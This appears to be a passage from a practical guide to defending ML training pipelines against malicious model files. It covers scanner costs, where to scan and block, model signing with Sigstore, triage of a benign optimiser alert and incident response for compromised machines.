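The main cost of a free scanner is staff time. The table gives invented figures for an organisation that scans 10,000 checkpoints a month and has already cut its false alarms to 32. It assumes that each remaining alarm takes 30 minutes to check, because the easy ones have already been eliminated.

| Hours per year | Open source | Commercial |
|---|---|---|
| Integration, spread over two years | 120 | 60 |
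| Updates and repeat tests | 96 | 24 |
| Checking alarms | 192 | 192 |
| Scan records and audit reports | 120 | 36 |
| Dealing with the supplier | 0 | 40 |
| Total | 528 | 352 |

At $100 an hour, the commercial product saves 176 hours, or $17,600. The highest licence fee worth paying is:

L = w(H₁ − H₂) + (C₁ − C₂) + aD(m₁ − m₂)

The subscript 1 stands for the free tools and 2 for the commercial one. H is staff hours per year, w is the cost of an hour, C is the yearly cost of machines, m is the miss rate, a is the number of malicious files that reach the scanner each year, and D is the average loss when one gets through.

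The last term, the value of better detection, can easily outweigh the others. If one malicious file arrived every five years, an incident cost $2 million and the commercial scanner's miss rate was five percentage points lower, better detection would be worth $20,000 a year. But reliably measuring a five-point difference could take several hundred varied malicious samples, and no supplier has published such a result. Unless the trial shows a clear advantage, a buyer should set this term to zero.

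The alarms matter more than the licence. Without the in-house exceptions, checking about 630 alarms a month at 15 minutes each would cost around $190,000 a year. If the commercial product halved the 32 remaining alarms, it would save another 96 hours and raise the break-even fee by only $9,600. The team should therefore write its exceptions before comparing quotes. Otherwise, it may credit a product with savings it could achieve through a week's work on its own training scripts.

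### Choose for the organisation

Open-source tools are the better starting point for most organisations that train models. They work on private checkpoints, the team can adapt them to its own classes, and the team will already have set them up for the trial. A commercial scanner is worth its fee only if it can read more of the organisation's files, raises fewer alarms or saves enough work.

| Factor | Favours open source | Favours commercial |
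|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Even model names and file paths must stay inside | The supplier's offline mode or limited data collection is acceptable |
| Formats | Mostly PyTorch, safetensors and GGUF | Many formats, which the product read correctly in the trial |
| Outside models | Few, or from a short list of publishers | Many, chosen by many different staff |
| Staff | Somebody can read a decompiled pickle and maintain the rules | Nobody has the time or skill |
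| Audit duties | A simple internal log is enough | Many teams need the same rules and records |

A small fine-tuning team with five engineers might download ten models a month, save 200 checkpoints and be able to keep almost everything in safetensors. ModelAudit and gguf-radar should be enough for this team, with PyTorch's restricted loader for the remaining pickles. If this work takes four hours a month, it costs $4,800 a year. A licence priced above that would cost more than the labour it saved, even if it removed all the work.

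A regulated company, such as a bank with 12 modelling teams, has the strongest case for buying a commercial product. Its teams may use joblib, Keras and PyTorch, and auditors may ask who approved a particular model a year ago. If the product saved each team seven hours of record-keeping a month, the bank would save 1,008 hours a year, worth about $100,000. The company should choose a product that scans locally, and keep a free scanner for second opinions and outages. Its trial should include many joblib files, some of them compressed.

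A frontier laboratory should build its main check from open-source code and a narrow allowlist, and run it inside the training network. Its weights are among its most valuable property, and it has engineers who can maintain a scanner. Because it trains the largest models, its checkpoints may also exceed a commercial product's file or memory limits. A commercial scanner could be useful on a separate machine for models that arrive from outside, since the supplier's research is most relevant to those models and the laboratory has less need to keep them secret. Inside the training network, the laboratory should consider only commercial products that work offline.

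None of the three should buy a file scanner to find trained-in backdoors unless it detects them in the paired test models.

### Questions and contract terms for suppliers

A buyer should put these questions in writing before the trial and check the answers against its results:

- Which of the trial files did the product skip or only partly read, and does the result show this clearly?
- What exactly leaves the organisation during a local scan, who can see it, and can the customer delete it?
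- What are the largest file, the largest number of files and the most memory that the scanner can handle?
- How quickly did the supplier respond to the last three published ways of bypassing scanners?
- Can a customer allow one class for one training script, or only for the whole organisation?

The contract should then cover the points that a trial cannot settle:

- a deadline for new detection rules after a public disclosure, including for offline installations
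- notice before any change to default rules, with time to repeat the trial
- prompt notice of security flaws in the scanner itself
- a ban on using the customer's files, scan results or model names for other purposes, and a deadline for deleting them
- a price limit based on a realistic number of files, since one distributed checkpoint may contain thousands
- permission to test the product against others and share the results with auditors
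- continued use of the last installed version during an outage or a dispute
- a minimum support period and the right to export all scan records

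## Put scanning into the training pipeline and handle alerts

A scanner protects an organisation only if nobody can load a checkpoint that hasn't been scanned. The organisation therefore needs to scan each checkpoint when it enters, changes hands or goes into use, and to decide beforehand which findings block the file and which only trigger an alert.

### Where to check and what to block

| Point | What to check | Block | Only warn |
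|---|---|---|---|
| Intake of outside models | The whole repository, at one fixed version | Dangerous imports, failed scans, banned formats, unreviewed Python code, a hash or signature that doesn't match | No signature from the publisher |
| Output of training, on saving | Imports, compared with the run's previous checkpoint | Nothing | A new import or a failed scan |
| Output of training, before loading | The checkpoint that the job is about to load | Dangerous or unknown imports, failed scans, a changed hash | An exception that will soon expire |
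| Entry to the model registry | The complete release folder | Banned formats, unresolved warnings, no record of the parent model or training code | An unusual score from a weight-analysis tool |
| Deployment | Signature, hashes and current approval | A file that differs from the approved one, an extra file, a withdrawn approval | An overdue rescan |

A strange import in a newly saved checkpoint shouldn't stop a large training run, because stopping would be expensive and the file is harmless until something loads it. Restarting from a checkpoint does load it, so a scan at that point has to block the restart if it finds a suspicious import. Google (2025) similarly recommends verifying a model before another training run uses it, as well as at upload and before deployment.

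Warnings pile up if nobody has to act on them. If the registry rejects any model with an unresolved warning, the training team has to resolve each warning before it can register the model.

### Rules for running the scans

The scanner should run on an isolated machine that holds no credentials, because it reads hostile files and a flaw in its code could let one of them take over the machine. Any credentials there would then be at risk, as the cloud keys were in the July intrusion at Hugging Face. The machine needs only read access to the files and a way to return a result. If a commercial product has to contact its supplier, the firewall can allow that one address. A payload that took over the machine could also return false passes, so the team should start a fresh machine for each outside model and keep the key that signs approvals elsewhere.

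The pipeline should treat a crash, a timeout or an unsupported file as a failed scan. Otherwise, an attacker could get a payload through in a file that the scanner can't read but the training program can. The pipeline should approve a folder only if the scanner reports success and its list of scanned files matches the folder's contents.

The scan has to cover the whole repository, because the payload may be in a Python file, a chat template or a forgotten pickle file. File filters can leave some of these unscanned. Palo Alto Networks gives an example that scans only the `.bin` and `.json` files in a Hugging Face repository. That filter would have skipped the malicious Python files in the fake Llama model from November 2026.

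The pipeline should record each verdict against the hashes of all the checkpoint's files rather than the model's name, because somebody can replace a file without changing the name. The record should also include the scanner's version and settings and any exceptions. The loading program should copy the checkpoint to a disk that nobody else can write to, then hash and load that copy. If it hashed the file in shared storage and then loaded it from there, an attacker could swap the file between the two reads.

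Hashing a 70-gigabyte checkpoint at one gigabyte per second takes 70 seconds. In a job with 64 processes, each could hash its own share of about 1.1 gigabytes, which takes roughly a second if the storage can keep up.

The team should rescan stored models when the scanner's rules change. It should also rescan a repository whenever its publisher updates it, since the poisoned GGUF models of November 2026 had clean templates at first. If the team has kept each file's list of imports, it can search those lists for a new denylist entry in seconds instead of rescanning every file. A fix to the code that reads files does require a full rescan, because the old lists may be incomplete.

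When a stored model fails a rescan, the team withdraws approval for its hashes, and the deployment check then blocks new deployments. This doesn't affect copies that are already running, so somebody has to find and stop them.

### How model signing works

A private database of hashes may be enough for one small team. When checkpoints move between teams or companies, the recipient also needs a digital signature to confirm that the list of hashes is genuine.

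Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a common format for signing models. It comes from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, and works with any file type. The usual way to use it is with Sigstore, an open-source signing service that saves developers from having to look after long-lived keys. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains the process for a training job, which goes roughly like this:

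1. The signing program calculates a hash for every file in the model's folder. It can hash very large files in parts.
2. It puts the file names and hashes into a single list, called a manifest.
3. The training job proves its identity to Sigstore, which issues a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model.
4. The program signs the manifest. Sigstore records the signature and certificate in a log that accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to old ones.
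5. The program saves the manifest, the signature and the material needed to check them in one small file beside the model.

To verify the model, the recipient's program first checks the signature and the signer's identity. It then hashes the files again and compares the hashes with those in the manifest. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) demonstrates this with Granite, IBM's family of open language models. Verification succeeded on the signed model, then failed after the tester deleted `config.json`, even though the weights were unchanged.

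Anybody with a Google or GitHub account can produce a valid Sigstore signature, so the recipient has to specify the identity it expects and check the signature against it. IBM, for example, publishes the address it uses to sign preview versions of Granite.

Signing the whole folder once is also safer than signing each file separately. With separate signatures, somebody could combine the weights from one release with the settings from another, and every file would still pass verification.

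NVIDIA has signed every model in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group whose members include Google and NVIDIA. Many public models still have no signature, so blocking all unsigned models at intake would be impractical. But a missing signature deserves investigation if the publisher normally signs its models.

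Sigstore's public log shows who signed something and when, which a laboratory with unreleased models may not want to reveal. According to Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), organisations can run a private copy of the service or sign with a key held in a hardware device. Those that use the public log should watch it for entries under their own identity, because an unexpected one may mean someone else is signing models in their name.

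### What a signature does not prove

A valid signature shows who signed the files and that nobody has changed them since, but not that they were harmless when the signer received them. HiddenLayer, which helped develop the signing standard, cites the SolarWinds attack, in which malicious software updates went unnoticed for months partly because they had a valid certificate. Google's guarantee for signed models likewise assumes that nobody has compromised the training system. If a malicious package adds code to a checkpoint before the training job signs it, the signature will still be valid.

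Two signatures are therefore more useful than one. The training job signs its output immediately, which exposes any later tampering. The registry signs the same files only after they pass the scan, and deployment systems accept only the registry's signature. The Coalition for Secure AI notes that an organisation's policy may still reject pickle files with valid signatures.

Software can enforce the last check. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* presents an add-on that verifies a model before the program using it starts, and blocks the program if verification fails. The add-on acts only on programs that have a particular label when Kubernetes creates them, so a program without the label would start unchecked unless the team adds a separate rule to reject it. The developers described the add-on as an early version, so it needs testing before anyone depends on it.

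### What to do with an alert

Somebody who can read a decompiled pickle should handle the alert with the engineer who wrote the training script. The engineer shouldn't be able to approve an exception alone, since an insider could then let a payload through.

1. **Quarantine the file.** Withdraw its approval by hash, stop any job that is about to load it, and move a copy to isolated storage. Keep the original, because it may be evidence.
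2. **Read the decompiled pickle.** Find the flagged import, the arguments it receives and what happens to the result. A shell command, a web address or a call whose result the file never uses makes an attack more likely.
3. **Trace the import to a library.** Check that the function exists in the installed version and what it does. A package name that differs by one letter from a familiar one is a bad sign. The four conditions that Trail of Bits sets for a safe import are a good test here.
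4. **Compare it with the code that saved the file.** The run's records should identify the exact version of the script. Look for the line that creates the object, and check whether earlier checkpoints from the run contain it.
5. **Allow it narrowly or escalate.** If the code fully explains the import, write an exception for that script and that use. If any part remains unexplained, pass the case to the security team.

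Alerts should go straight to the security team when a new import appears halfway through a run with no change in the code, or when a file's hash has changed since the job saved it.

The same approach works for other files. If a custom operator looks suspicious, for example, an analyst checks the library that is supposed to supply it.

### A false alarm from an optimiser

Suppose a training run can't restart because the scanner has flagged `functools.partial` in the saved state of the optimiser. The team wrote this optimiser itself, and it stores a rule for lowering the learning rate. The relevant part of the decompiled pickle, slightly simplified, looks like this:

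```
from functools import partial
from trainlib.schedules import cosine_decay
_var0 = partial(cosine_decay)
_var0.__setstate__((cosine_decay, (), {'total_steps': 240000}, None))
result = {'param_groups': [{'lr': 0.0003, 'lr_rule': _var0}]}
```

Here `partial` prepares the function `cosine_decay` with one argument filled in, the length of the run (240,000 steps). Loading the file doesn't call `cosine_decay`, but the optimiser will call it during training. The alert is reasonable, because a malicious file could prepare `os.system` in the same way. The command would then run only after training resumed, by which time a dynamic scan of the loading step would have finished.

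The analyst finds that `partial` comes from Python's standard library and `trainlib` is the team's own package. The script contains a line that creates the same rule with the same number of steps. An engineer added that line the day before, which explains why older checkpoints triggered no alerts. The pickle stores only the function's name, `cosine_decay`, so the analyst also checks its code on the training machines. The code matches the reviewed version and only does arithmetic.

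This is a false alarm. The exception should permit `partial` only with `cosine_decay`, only with a number for `total_steps`, and only in checkpoints from this script. A list of import names, such as the one for Fickling's loading hook, can't include those conditions, so allowing `partial` there would also let a file use it with any other permitted function.

A better solution is to change the script to save 240,000 as an ordinary number and recreate the rule after loading. This removes both imports from future checkpoints. The team can approve the one waiting checkpoint by its hash, and the run can continue.

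### When the payload is real

The team first needs to know which machines loaded the file. It can find out quickly if the loading program logs the hash, machine and time of every load. If no machine loaded it, the team keeps the quarantined copy, deletes the others and investigates how the file arrived.

The team should treat every machine that did load it as compromised, even if training carried on normally. The payload may have copied credentials within seconds or installed a program that survives a restart. The response has to happen in a sensible order:

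1. Disconnect the machines from the network, but leave them switched on. Their memory may hold the only copy of a program that the payload downloaded.
2. Copy the memory, disks and checkpoints before changing anything else.
3. Revoke every credential that the machines could read, including cloud keys, Hugging Face tokens and signing keys. Give replacements only to clean machines, since a payload that is still running could steal the new ones too.
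4. Search the access logs for any use of the old credentials since the first load, and check the signing log for unexpected entries.
5. Rebuild the machines from a clean software image.

The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) recommends making forensic copies before containing an attack. Disconnecting the affected machine from the network first is a reasonable exception, because copying a large disk can take hours and the payload could be sending out model weights the whole time.

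The team then has to trace every model trained from the malicious checkpoint, which is easy if the registry records each model's parent. It is easier to forget that the team also has to trace every checkpoint the compromised machines could have changed, including those from unrelated runs.

In the earlier example, a ten-day run on 64 processors saves a checkpoint every hour. Suppose somebody altered the checkpoint from hour 100, and the job loaded it after a crash. All 140 later checkpoints would be suspect. The team could return to the hour-99 checkpoint, provided its hash matches a record stored where the training machines couldn't edit it. Repeating the remaining 141 hours would use 9,024 processor-hours.

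The attacker controlled the training machines, and a file scan can't show whether they changed the weights or the training data. Passing a scan is therefore not enough reason to keep the later checkpoints, even though keeping them would be much cheaper.

Partners or customers who received any of these models need the hashes so they can search their own systems. The company should involve its lawyers from the first day because some reporting deadlines are short. The Coalition for Secure AI names three sets of strict European rules, which cover critical infrastructure, financial institutions and personal data. It also recommends a review within one or two weeks of resolving the incident. The review should lead to a new scanner rule, followed by a rescan of everything in storage.

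### What official guidance asks for

The most relevant government guidance comes from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025). Agencies from seven other countries, including the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), co-signed the guidance, which was last updated in March 2026. The agencies ask organisations to validate models on retrieval, prefer formats that can't run code, check hashes or signatures, keep a registry of approved versions, and have an incident response plan for the AI supply chain.

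The agencies suggest considering scanners, but warn that their effectiveness can be hard to verify and that users should assess it themselves. They recommend quarantining outside data but don't repeat this advice for models, although the reasons for it apply equally to both.

CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, did not sign that guidance, but it worked with the NSA, the FBI and foreign partners on *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (April 2024). It advises organisations to inspect an outside model in a secure development area, using approved AI scanners where these exist, before running it in the main business environment. *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025), from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, reports that the NSA followed this in May 2025 with ten recommendations on protecting the data that AI systems use. These are more relevant to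 poisoned training data than to malicious files.

NIST, the US standards institute, supplies much of the shared vocabulary. The Australian guidance uses NIST's classification of attacks, which puts malicious code in a model package and malware hidden in its weights under the same identifier, NISTAML.05. The Coalition for Secure AI bases its plan on NIST's general guide to incident response, SP 800-61r3. Under the plan, an organisation decides in advance who may put new weights into production and keeps an inventory of its models and datasets.

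ETSI, a European standards body, has the most formal requirements. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) builds on guidelines from the NCSC and CISA and on a UK government code of practice, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it. "Shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation:

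| What ETSI asks for | Strength | What the pipeline can provide |
|---|---|---|
| An inventory of assets, with version control and authentication | Shall | Registry records tied to file hashes |
| Separate environments for development and tuning | Shall | Isolated training machines with limited permissions |
| New evaluations of released models before use | Shall | Tests at intake, in addition to the scan |
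| Hashes for model components given to others | Shall | The signed manifest |
| Tested plans for incidents and recovery | Shall | A rehearsal with a harmless test file |
| A known good state that the organisation can restore | Should | Older checkpoints, with hashes stored separately |
| Security tests after a major update, as for a new version | Should | A full scan and new behavioural tests |

None of these provisions explicitly requires a file scanner. An organisation could meet all of them and still load a malicious pickle if its hashes were correct and its evaluations tested only the model's answers. The rehearsal is probably the most revealing exercise, because the team puts an inert test checkpoint into storage, lets a disposable machine load it, and times how long staff take to find that machine, replace its credentials and list every model that depends on the file.
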